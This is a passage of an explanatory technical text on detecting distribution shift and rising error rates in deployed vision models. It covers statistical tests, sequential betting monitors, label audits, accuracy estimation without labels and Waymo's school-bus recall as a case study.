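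The next step is to reduce each frame to a short list of numbers, called features, because many statistical tests lose power when they compare thousands of pixels at once. Engineers can compute simple properties such as brightness, use the class probabilities that the deployed classifier produces, or take an embedding, the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent an image internally. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, took embeddings of 512 to 1,536 numbers from foundation models, large networks trained on very broad collections of images. Information about the recording can also be useful. CheXstray, a chest X-ray monitor mentioned in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), checks the metadata of the image files along with image features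 and model outputs.

Every reduction discards some information, and changes in that information will go unnoticed. A classifier that has learned to ignore brightness may produce the same probabilities at noon and at dusk. Rabanser and colleagues concede that such cases can be constructed, but expect them to be very unlikely without a deliberate attack. That seems a reasonable guess for weather, but for a slow camera fault it would be safer to also monitor a few image properties directly.

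A window is the batch of field inputs that engineers compare with the reference sample. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tried windows of 16, 32 and 64 aerial images and found that larger ones generally detected more shifts. But larger windows take longer to fill, which matters on a drone. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, report that Amazon's cloud monitoring service analyses inputs in hourly batches. Hourly batches would work badly for a stop-sign detector whose reference sample mixed day and night, because every hour after dark would look like a shift. The manufacturer would have to use windows of several weeks or compare night frames only with night frames.

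### Four measures of difference

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one feature at a time. For each value z, let F(z) be the share of frames whose feature is at most z. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

Z = max over z of |F_reference(z) − F_field(z)|

If 30% of the reference frames and 45% of the field frames fall below a certain brightness, the gap at that brightness is 0.15. With 1,000 reference frames and 400 field frames, a gap of more than about 0.08 is significant at the 5% level, meaning chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

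If a monitor runs a separate test on each of 32 independent features, at least one test will raise a false alarm 81% of the time when each test has a 5% error rate. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate, α, by the number of tests, K, and raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/K. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing has changed. For 32 features and α = 5%, the threshold is about 0.16%, and the gap needed for an alarm rises from 0.08 to about 0.11. The correction works however the features depend on one another, but it makes small changes harder to detect.

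The population stability index (PSI) comes from banking, where analysts use it to check whether loan applicants still resemble those on whom a credit score was built. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* describes the usual calculation, which divides the reference data into about ten bins of equal size and counts the new data in the same bins. If rⱼ and fⱼ are the reference and field shares of bin j, then:

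PSI = Σ (fⱼ − rⱼ) · ln(fⱼ / rⱼ)

The population stability index (PSI) is the sum of the two KL divergences, from field to reference and from reference to field, so empty bins cause the same problem as before. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 indicates no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial one.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together. It requires a kernel k(a, b), a measure of similarity that equals 1 for identical frames and falls towards 0 as their features move apart. Rabanser and colleagues used exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), with σ set to the median distance between frames. The statistic is:

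MMD² = average k within the field data + average k within the reference sample − 2 × average k between the two

Suppose the average similarity is 0.70 within the field data, 0.62 within the reference sample and 0.55 between them. Then MMD² is 0.70 + 0.62 − 1.10 = 0.22. If both sets came from the same distribution, the three averages would be about equal and MMD² would be near zero. To find out how large MMD² can get by chance, engineers pool all the frames, split them at random many times and recalculate it each time. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) takes its threshold from 1,000 such splits of the reference data alone, so engineers could set the threshold before any field input arrives.

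MMD can detect changes that KS tests on individual features miss, such as fog shifting from daytime to night while the overall shares of dark frames and foggy frames stay the same.

The fourth method is to train a classifier to tell field frames from reference frames, using half of each set for training and the other half for testing. If the sets are of equal size and nothing has changed, the classifier will be right about half the time. With 400 held-out frames, the standard error of guessing is √(0.5 × 0.5/400) = 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 56% would be 2.4 standard errors above chance, enough for an alarm at the 5% level. One drawback is that the frames used for training can't be used in the test.

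### Comparisons of the methods

Rabanser and colleagues tried combinations of features and statistical tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They altered the images by adding noise, rotating or shifting them, removing part of one class, or making tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. The table shows the share of shifts that each of four combinations detected at the 5% significance level.

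| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier that separates field from reference | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

KS tests on the class probabilities of an ordinary image classifier did best overall, so a manufacturer could build a shift detector from a model it already had. Surprisingly, separate KS tests performed about as well as MMD, even with the conservative Bonferroni correction. Detection rates depended heavily on the size of the shift. With 100 images, the best KS method detected 82% of large shifts and 14% of small ones. It detected 25% of shifts that affected only a tenth of the images.

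More recent work has mostly improved the features used for the comparison. Keser and colleagues found that embeddings from foundation models were much better than those from ordinary image classifiers at recognising driving scenes with unfamiliar objects, though the advantage was less consistent for changes in weather. Nobody has found a test that works best in every setting, and *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* warns that the choice of test can drastically affect sensitivity.

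In an experiment from November 2026, Almansour and Tonguz trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and then used photographs from two others. For one pair of collections, a small network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between the two curves instead of taking the largest, detected this shift reliably even with 16 images. The Hellinger distance, a measure based on binned shares, needed more. Each method's results also varied with the collection and with the network that supplied the features. But the detection rate counts only windows that had shifted, so a method that raised an alarm on every window would score 100%. Every image in those windows also came from the new collection, whereas in service a change will often affect only some frames.

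### Significance and size

The night-flying example shows why engineers need to know both whether a change is real and how large it is. The designers assumed that 10% of frames would be taken at night. Suppose that, of 400 independent field frames, 13% are. If the true share is still 10%, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/400) = 0.015, and:

z = (0.13 − 0.10)/0.015 = 2.0

Chance would produce a deviation this large in either direction about 4.6% of the time, so a test at the 5% level raises an alarm. The PSI, with one bin for night and one for day, is:

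PSI = 0.03 × ln(0.13/0.10) − 0.03 × ln(0.87/0.90) ≈ 0.009

This is less than a tenth of the rule of thumb's threshold for a small change. A rise to 40% would give a PSI of about 0.54, more than twice the threshold for a substantial change. With the miss rates assumed earlier for day and night, a night share of 13% would raise the overall miss rate only from 3% to 3.3%, while a share of 40% would raise it above the limit.

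With enough data, a significance test detects even trivial differences, as the chi-squared test did on the simulated aircraft encounters. With a million independent frames, a rise from 10% to 10.1% gives a z of 3.3, so a manufacturer with a large fleet will find a significant difference in almost every feature. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, reports that practitioners complain that two-sample tests raise too many alarms and that recipients stop paying attention.

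The fixed thresholds used with the population stability index (PSI) do not account for the amount of data. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that analysts use them without considering how often they produce false or missed alarms. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) explains that the threshold should fall as the sample grows and rise with the number of bins. With ten bins and a very large reference sample, the PSI of n field frames averages about 9/n when nothing has changed. For 50 frames that is 0.18, so the fixed thresholds would usually indicate a small change where there was none.

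Nigenda and colleagues combine the two ideas. They ask how likely the field data would be if it came from a distribution within a distance ε of the reference. In the example, engineers might decide that a night share of up to 15% is acceptable. An observed 13% then raises no alarm however many frames there are, while 40% in 400 frames is 14 standard errors above the acceptable limit. Choosing ε is the hard part. Engineers could derive it for the night share from the miss rates by day and night, but nobody knows how much change is too much for the 200th number in an embedding.

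### Why consecutive frames are not independent

The z of 2.0 assumed 400 independent frames. Suppose instead that the frames come from 20 drives, with 20 frames from each, and that every drive is entirely by day or entirely at night. Three night drives would then give a night share of 15%. If an engineer treats the frames as independent, z is 3.3, which looks like strong evidence of a change. But the engineer has only 20 observations, one per drive. If each drive has a 10% chance of being at night, three or more of the 20 will be night drives 32% of the time.

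KS tests, MMD and classifiers all have this problem. A classifier may also recognise a particular street and so do well on held-out frames from the same drive. One remedy is to keep a single frame from each drive. Another is to keep all the frames from a drive together, both in the random splits and when dividing data for a classifier. Either remedy greatly reduces the effective amount of data, which is a smaller problem for a fleet of thousands of cars than for a manufacturer with six test aircraft.

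Rabanser and colleagues left correlation between adjacent time steps as an open problem. It is still a practical problem, since Liu and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also assume independent inputs.

### Testing every day

Suppose a manufacturer runs one test a day at the 5% level, with new data each day. If nothing ever changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 days is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

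A Bonferroni correction would require the manufacturer to decide in advance how many tests it will run, even though a car may stay in service for 15 years. Sequential methods avoid this requirement by keeping one running total of evidence that engineers can check at any time. *WATCH* (2025), a paper on monitoring deployed AI, traces such methods back at least to a test published by the statistician Abraham Wald in 1945.

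A conformal test martingale is a sequential method that works like a gambler betting against the claim that nothing has changed. Liu and colleagues use a version with a fixed reference sample:

1. A fixed function turns each input into one score. Their image experiment uses the entropy of a classifier's output, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes.
2. The monitor ranks the new score against the reference sample. The rank p is the share of reference scores that are no higher. If nothing has changed, p averages about 1/2.
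3. Before each input arrives, the monitor chooses a bet η between −1 and 1. A positive bet pays off if the score ranks high, and a negative one if it ranks low.
4. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each input by 1 + κ(η(p − 1/2) − |η|ε). The term |η|ε is a charge on every bet, because a limited reference sample may itself be slightly off. The constant κ = 1/(1/2 + ε) only sets the scale.
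5. The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%.

The charge ensures that no bet is favourable while nothing changes, so the expected wealth never rises above 1. If more than one gambler in 20 could reach a wealth of 20 and stop there, the average wealth would be above 1. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the monitor runs, provided the reference sample isn't unusually far from the truth. If there is a 5% chance that it is, the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 9.75%.

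With 1,000 reference images and the same 5% allowance, ε is about 0.043. Suppose the monitor always bets η = 0.5 and every score after a shift has a rank of 0.8. Its wealth then grows by about 24% per image and reaches 20 after 15 images. But if 100 normal images, each with a rank of 0.5, come before the shift, the charge reduces the wealth to less than 2% of its initial value, and detection takes 34 images after the shift instead of 15. After years of normal driving, a monitor that always made this bet would have almost no wealth left.

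Liu and colleagues solve the problem by dividing the initial wealth among many bettors, each of which keeps its share in cash until a different start time. Some bettor therefore starts soon after any shift with its money intact. The detection delay then grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period, and they prove that no method with the same guarantee against false alarms can avoid that growth.

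In one experiment, the monitor received 8,000 normal photographs followed by severely corrupted ones, with a reference sample of 1,000. The median detection delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for an earlier method with a fixed reference sample. But the experiment used the strongest level of corruption, so light fog would presumably take longer to detect. If engineers keep one frame per drive to make the inputs independent, a delay of 51 images becomes a delay of 51 drives. A large fleet can complete those within an hour, but a single aircraft sampled once per flight might need weeks.

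Older conformal martingales, such as the one that *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes, rank each input among all those seen so far, so after a shift the new inputs enter the comparison group and soon look normal. A fixed reference sample avoids this problem. But Kuang and Xia (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* that reusing the same sample means the ranks aren't independent of one another. If the sample happens to contain too many low scores, every later input will rank too high. Liu and colleagues account for this with the charge on each bet, while Kuang and Xia calculate the exact distribution of the next rank given all the earlier ones and bet against that. They also prove that the size of the reference sample limits how well any method that makes no assumptions about the distribution can detect shifts, however much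 field data is collected.

The choice of bet also affects which changes are detected, because the bet in step 4 wins only if the average rank moves. If a faulty exposure control makes half the frames too dark and the other half too bright, the brightness ranks move to both ends, but their average can stay at 1/2. Kuang and Xia include a bet on the spread of the ranks to detect this kind of change.

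A manufacturer may not need to limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole life of a product. Classical methods instead control the average time between false alarms. They will eventually raise one, but their delay in detecting a change doesn't grow with the length of the quiet period before it. They may be the better choice for a fleet whose engineers can investigate a false alarm every year or two.

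### Scores for single inputs

A windowed test can't help when a vehicle encounters a single strange object, such as a sofa on the motorway. Engineers instead use an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which measures how much a single input differs from the reference data. One kind of score uses the classifier's highest class probability, on the assumption that the classifier will be less confident about unfamiliar images. Another estimates how densely the reference data surrounds the new image in embedding space. In *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously*, Stocco and Tonella used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on normal driving scenes, it reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error serves as the score.

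Engineers usually set the threshold by deciding how many false alarms on normal inputs they will accept. Stocco and Tonella observe that monitors of this kind reach a high detection rate only with a high rate of false alarms. In Almansour and Tonguz's experiment, single-image scores separated two groups of images poorly. A threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly misclassified 83% to 88% of the other.

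The best combination in Keser and colleagues' tests did far better. With a threshold that flags 5% of normal street scenes, it missed 16% of scenes from a collection of real road hazards and 2% of scenes with artificial objects. It detected the thickest artificial fog every time, but missed about a third of real rainy scenes.

Even an excellent score has a base-rate problem, because novel inputs are rare. Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 is novel, and a detector flags 95% of novel frames and 5% of normal ones. In a million frames:

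- 100 are novel, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are normal, and the detector flags 49,995 of them.

Only 95 of the 50,090 flags are right, or about 0.2%. At 15 frames a second, the vehicle would get about 45 false alarms a minute. For half the flags to be right, the detector could flag only about one normal frame in 10,500. Benchmarks can hide this problem because they contain a far higher share of novel images than a road does. Requiring several flags in a row helps less than it seems because consecutive frames are so similar.

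A detector like this may still be useful for deciding what to record, even though it is useless for deciding when to brake. The flagged frames make up 5% of the total but contain 95% of the novel ones, so a person reviewing them will find novel frames about 19 times as often as in a random selection. Engineers can also feed the scores into a sequential test, as Liu and colleagues do with entropy. The test checks whether novel frames are becoming more common, so false alarms at a steady rate do no harm.

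### Finding the cause of an alarm

Once a test raises an alarm, engineers need to know which inputs caused it. Separate KS tests identify the features that changed, which is informative if the feature is brightness but much less so if it is an anonymous number in an embedding. MMD gives a single value for all the features together. A classifier that separates field from reference data is the most helpful because it can rank the frames by how confidently it classifies them as field data. Rabanser and colleagues noticed the leaning sixes in MNIST by looking at the top of such a ranking.

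The frames may show what changed but not why. Leest and colleagues give the example of a web shop whose monitor reports a sudden drop in page visits by younger users. If the shop is running an advertising campaign for older customers, the engineers can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger people shop, the model needs retraining. If a change in the data format has corrupted the input, someone has to repair it.

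A rise in dark frames from a fleet of cars could come from winter, more evening journeys or a camera that underexposes its images. Software can also be the cause. Hodge and colleagues mention a module that assumes Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. To tell these causes apart, engineers need calendars, maintenance records and lists of recent software changes, which a monitor of inputs alone doesn't have. The software package in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) therefore raises an alarm and deliberately leaves the response to its users.

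Even when engineers have found the cause, they may not know whether the detector now makes more mistakes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) shows that conformal test martingales don't generally distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones. In its simulations, some harmful shifts never triggered an alarm.

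## The view that errors and harm should be tracked, not inputs

Safety requirements limit how often a system makes errors or hurts people. The stop-sign requirement began with a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, and a vehicle can meet it no matter how much its camera frames change. Engineers who hold the third view therefore measure errors directly and accept that they need labels to do so.

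One argument for tracking errors and harm is that people are poor judges of which changes in the inputs matter. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas tested a network on handwritten digits altered in several ways. Moving the digit sideways looks like the mildest alteration, but it was the only one that consistently reduced the network's accuracy. With colour photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out that some unusual individual inputs are harmless and some ordinary ones lead to errors, so they would judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it catches.

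### Signals of error

The most direct signal of errors comes from an audit, in which engineers draw recorded inputs at random and people label them. The share of errors in a random draw is an unbiased estimate of the share in the field, but the share among inputs selected by a trigger is not.

Other signals take less work to collect but are harder to interpret. Some outcomes become known only later, such as a biopsy result that shows whether a scan was read correctly. Disagreement between sources can be detected immediately. If a map shows a stop sign where the camera detector finds none, one of them is wrong, and a person can check which. But if a sign is too new for the map and hidden in fog, both sources miss it and no disagreement appears. Human interventions are also ambiguous. A cautious safety driver brakes before anyone knows whether the vehicle would have braked, so some interventions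 mark errors that would never have happened.

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, connects such signals to the assurance argument through safety performance indicators. Each indicator links a measured quantity and a threshold to a specific claim. If the field value crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds as written, even if nobody has been injured, and the manufacturer has to find out why. For the stop-sign vehicle, one indicator could be the share of frames within 80 metres in which the detector misses a sign. Another could be the number of stop lines per 1,000 miles that the vehicle crosses without stopping. If the second rises while the first stays level, either the fault is outside the detector or the requirement on frames was wrong.

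### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose a detector missed 3% of stop signs before release. In an audit of 500 independent frames that each contain a stop sign, engineers would expect 15 misses, with a standard error of:

√(0.03 × 0.97/500) = 0.0076, or 0.76 percentage points

If they find 30 misses, or 6%, the rise is 0.03/0.0076 = 3.9 standard errors, which would hardly ever happen by chance. If they raise an alarm at 22 misses, they will catch a true rise to 6% about 95% of the time and raise a false alarm in about 5% of audits when the miss rate has not changed. To detect a smaller rise, from 3% to 3.5%, equally clearly, they would need 36 times as many frames, or 18,000.

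If one frame in 200 contains a stop sign, engineers would have to draw about 100,000 frames at random to get 500 with stop signs. They can't use the detector to select frames, because the purpose of the audit is to find signs that the detector missed. They could use a map of known signs and take one frame from each approach, which also keeps the frames roughly independent, but the result would then apply only to signs on the map.

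Engineers can also label difficult frames more heavily, as long as they correct for it afterwards. Suppose an out-of-distribution score flags 5% of the frames with signs. People label 250 flagged frames and find that the detector missed 24% of the signs, and 250 unflagged ones and find that it missed 1.9%. The plain average is 13%, but the estimate for the field is:

0.05 × 24% + 0.95 × 1.9% = 3.0%

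This estimate is slightly less precise than one from 500 random frames, but the engineers get about 65 misses to study instead of 15.

Audits become impractical for rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 inputs, people must label about 300,000 random inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing it once, by the same formula as the 3/n rule. At 30 seconds per label, that is 2,500 hours of work. Yet a passenger would encounter the failure about once every two hours on average if the camera takes 15 frames a second. To find it, engineers need another sign of trouble, such as hard braking or a complaint.

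### Waymo's recall over stopped school buses

Reports from the road exposed a fault in the released software of Waymo's driverless taxis. In a release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the taxis predict what other road users will do. The taxis already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, the software sometimes classified a taxi that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus. The taxi then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

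Waymo described the events to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and field monitoring identified the first known event on 22 September. In October, engineers analysing a rise in the rate of such events found the cause. The company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule, and decided on a recall in December. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. The filing doesn't describe Waymo's tests before release, but they evidently didn't stop the faulty version from going into service.

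Comparing inputs would probably not have helped, because school buses looked the same before and after the release. An audit of the bus detector might also have found nothing, because the cars had typically slowed or stopped for the bus before driving on. The change was in how often the cars made a forbidden manoeuvre. A raw count of these manoeuvres could also rise when schools reopen and more buses are on the road, so engineers need the rate per bus encountered.

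The fault was also rare per mile. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened an investigation after a media report from Atlanta, reports that Waymo drove about two million miles a week. The 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, or about one per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a test drive of 100,000 miles would have had about an 8% chance of producing one. Citations understate the number of events, though. Staging an encounter with a stopped bus would also have cost much less than driving more miles.

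Some of the evidence came from outside Waymo. According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, the Austin school district listed 19 incidents in a letter that NHTSA released in November 2025.

Incidents continued after the fix. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board. If Waymo had used the assistant's answers as labels, it would have counted the decision to pass the bus as correct.

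In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix had been adequate, in an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles. Reuters reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has received no citation involving a school bus since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

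### Tests that respond only to harm

Engineers who repeat an audit every week accumulate false alarms, just as they do with repeated tests of inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced a sequential test that avoids this and ignores harmless shifts:

1. Engineers choose a loss between 0 and 1 for each labelled input. The simplest choice is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, but a missed sign at 20 metres could count for more than one at 80.
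2. From labelled data collected before release, they calculate an upper bound U on the original risk, which is the average loss.
3. After each new label from the field, they calculate a lower bound L on the average risk so far. They use a kind of bound that holds at all times at once, so they can look at it as often as they like.
4. They raise an alarm when L exceeds U + ε, where ε is the increase they are willing to tolerate.

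If U is wrong with probability at most 2.5%, and L is ever wrong with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift, because the labels give the current correct answers. Labels may also arrive late and in batches.

The margins can add up to more than a safety engineer would want. In one of the paper's simulations, with 1,000 labelled items from before release, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured risk. With a tolerance of 5 points, the test raises no alarm until L is about 7.5 points above that measured risk. The method also allows a manufacturer whose safety analysis sets a limit of 5% misses to compare L directly with 5% instead.

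Another weakness is that L refers to the average over the whole period of use. Suppose a detector misses 3% of signs over 10,000 labelled approaches and then starts missing 10%. The overall average reaches 5% only after another 4,000 approaches.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk instead. Their method is a betting game like the one for inputs, but the bets are on errors. With a loss zᵢ for each labelled input and a limit ε on the risk, the wealth after t labels is:

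Mₜ = Π (1 + λᵢ(zᵢ − ε))

As before, the monitor places each bet λᵢ in advance and raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20. With a 5% limit on the miss rate and a constant bet of 1, each miss multiplies the wealth by 1.95 and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.95. If the true miss rate is 5%, the expected factor is 0.05 × 1.95 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 1, so the wealth doesn't grow on average. At a 10% miss rate, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 145 labels, and at 20% after about 32. At 6%, the expected factor is slightly above 1, but the wealth still tends to shrink over time because the bet is too large for such a small rise in the miss rate. Even the best constant bet for a 6% rate would need about 3,000 labels to raise an alarm.

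As with bets on inputs, a long quiet period uses up the wealth and delays a later alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a classical remedy: start a new test at every label and raise an alarm as soon as any test's wealth reaches a threshold. Keeping false alarms at least 10,000 labels apart on average requires a threshold of 10,000 instead of 20. Detecting a rise to 10% misses then takes about 450 labels.

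Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of labels needed by using a second model to guess the missing ones. In an invented example, the second model's guesses for 10,000 unlabelled frames give an estimate that the detector misses 4.0% of signs. On 500 audited frames, the guesses give 3.6%, but people find 5.0%. The guesses are 1.4 points too low on the audited frames, so the corrected estimate is 4.0 + 1.4 = 5.4%. This correction keeps the estimate unbiased even if the second model is poor, but a good second model makes the estimate more precise because its guesses rise and fall with the true errors.

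In their image experiment, noise gradually increased and the risk passed the limit at step 600. With one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step, their method raised an alarm at about step 760. A test using only the labelled images raised one at about step 800. A method without labels, taken from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), never raised an alarm. The second model thus shortened the delay by about a fifth, a useful but modest gain. The experiment allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter setting would have taken longer.

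### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods try to estimate a deployed classifier's error rate without labels for the field data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) does this using the classifier's confidence. If the classifier is wrong on 3% of labelled images before release, the method finds the confidence level that 3% of those images fall below. If 7% of field images fall below the same level, the estimated error rate is now 7%. In the paper's experiments, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method assumes that confidence falls in step with accuracy.

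Other methods assume a particular type of shift. Under covariate shift, engineers can reweight the old error rates by the new mix of inputs, as in the night-flying example, where a night share of 40% gave a miss rate of 6%. This works only if the old data covers every kind of input that now occurs. Under label shift, they can instead reweight them by the new mix of correct answers, which they can infer from the inputs if each class still looks the same.

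The two assumptions can give different answers for the same data. Imagine a crude detector that reports a stop sign whenever a frame contains a red patch. In the reference sample, 20% of frames show a stop sign. A red patch appears in 90% of those and in 10% of the others, so the detector is wrong 10% of the time and 26% of all frames contain red. In the field, the share of frames with red rises to 50%:

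- If this is a label shift, half of the frames now show a stop sign, and the detector is still wrong 10% of the time.
- If it is a covariate shift, 31% of frames with red still show no stop sign and 3% of frames without red still show one. The detector is now wrong about 17% of the time.

No number of unlabelled frames can show which is true. Garg and colleagues prove that unlabelled data determines an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift are strong enough to determine the correct labels too. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) likewise states that nobody can meaningfully predict the new labels without assumptions about the shift.

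None of these methods can detect concept shift when it leaves the frames unchanged. If the hand-held stop boards from the earlier example gain legal force and appear in 2% of frames, the detector's outputs and confidence stay the same, and so does any estimate calculated from frames and outputs. But if the detector ignores the boards, its true error rate rises by two percentage points. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives the same warning about confidence-based estimates, since a model can remain confident in answers that have become wrong.

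Newer methods make better estimates under narrower assumptions. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, focus on changes in how a scanner or camera acquires images. They adjust the model's confidence separately for each class, because a classifier is often too confident about common classes and not confident enough about rare ones. The adjustment also lets them estimate sensitivity, the share of real cases that the model finds. A hospital may care more about sensitivity than accuracy, because a model that calls every scan healthy can be nearly 100% accurate when disease is rare. They report that their method reduced estimation error by 43% in real-world classification tasks.

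Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict where the deployed model makes large errors, and monitor how many field inputs it flags. The second model predicted error poorly, explaining less than 30% of the variation, but it only had to separate large errors from small ones, and its flags caught between 40% and 90% of the large ones. The method's limit on false alarms holds if wrongly flagged inputs don't become more common in the field than they were before release. That assumption would fail if, for example, a harmless new camera setting made easy frames look difficult. In tests where groups missing from the training data gradually reappeared, the share of false flags usually stayed below 25%, though it sometimes reached 40%.

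Engineers need labels to check whether a model's confidence still matches its accuracy. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025), a chart compared a classifier's confidence with the outcomes. Images of a new subtype began to appear at item 3,501, and the chart raised an alarm at item 3,533. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that a model can become overconfident while its accuracy stays the same. An audit that only counted errors would miss this, and estimates based on the model's confidence would be too optimistic.

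### Safety monitors learned from degraded images

Researchers at the University of York trained a monitor to recognise conditions in which a classifier performs badly. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, started with a classifier for German speed-limit signs that was right on 98% of 4,110 clear test images. They added haze by mixing each pixel x with a haze colour C:

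x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

They also blurred the images. With five levels of haze and five of blur, including none, they obtained 25 versions of the test set, or 102,750 images. They measured the classifier's accuracy on each version and assigned it a safety level:

| Classifier's accuracy | Response of the vehicle | Versions of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | Normal operation | 15 |
| 40% to 70% | Limited top speed | 7 |
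| Below 40% | Hand over to a person or stop | 3 |

The researchers assigned each image the level of its version and trained a second neural network to predict that level from the image alone. It was right 92% of the time. The network needs no labels in use because the researchers had already measured how accuracy varies with image quality. Unlike an out-of-distribution score, its output also corresponds to a specific response.

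The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because a monitor that always chose normal operation would have been right 60% of the time. The researchers also shuffled the degraded images before dividing them into training and test sets, so copies of the same sign probably ended up in both, and the monitor may do worse on signs it has never seen. The haze and blur were artificial and covered each image evenly, whereas real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones. Vardal and colleagues call these initial experiments and plan to use more realistic degradation.

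The monitor also predicts how well the classifier does on average in such conditions, not whether it is right about the current sign. Under the example thresholds, the classifier may misread nearly 30% of signs in some conditions that count as normal operation. Because the monitor learned only about haze and blur, engineers can't assume it would respond to snow on a sign, and it could not detect a change in the traffic rules.

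### Harm that arrives too late

Critics of this view object that a manufacturer should not have to wait for accidents to learn that something is wrong. Its defenders reply that errors usually come long before injuries. Waymo identified its fault from traffic violations, without a collision. A stop-sign detector can miss a sign in many frames before a vehicle misses the sign entirely, and most missed signs don't lead to a crash.

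The delay is also shorter for more serious faults. In the betting example, a 20% miss rate took 32 labels to detect, compared with 145 for a 10% rate. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows more generally that the expected delay falls as the shift becomes more harmful.

These replies work best for frequent errors that people can label quickly. They are weaker when a hospital learns of a missed tumour months later, or when a failure is so rare that 300,000 labels may include only one case. Engineers then have to rely on earlier signals, such as a change in inputs, even though harmless changes will set off some of the alarms.

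### Outcomes that the system has changed

A harder objection is that acting on a system's warnings can make correct warnings look wrong. A hospital model might flag 1,000 patients as about to deteriorate, of whom 300 would do so without extra care. If doctors treat all 1,000 and prevent half of the 300 cases, only 150 flagged patients deteriorate, so 15% of the warnings appear correct when the true figure was 30%. More effective treatment would lower the apparent rate further, and a test that tracks this rate would raise an alarm because the model had helped.

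Timans and colleagues mention an argument by van Amsterdam and others that an effective model should change the world it operates in, so a distribution shift can be a sign of success. Timans and colleagues propose continuous monitoring, but this doesn't show what would have happened without the warning.

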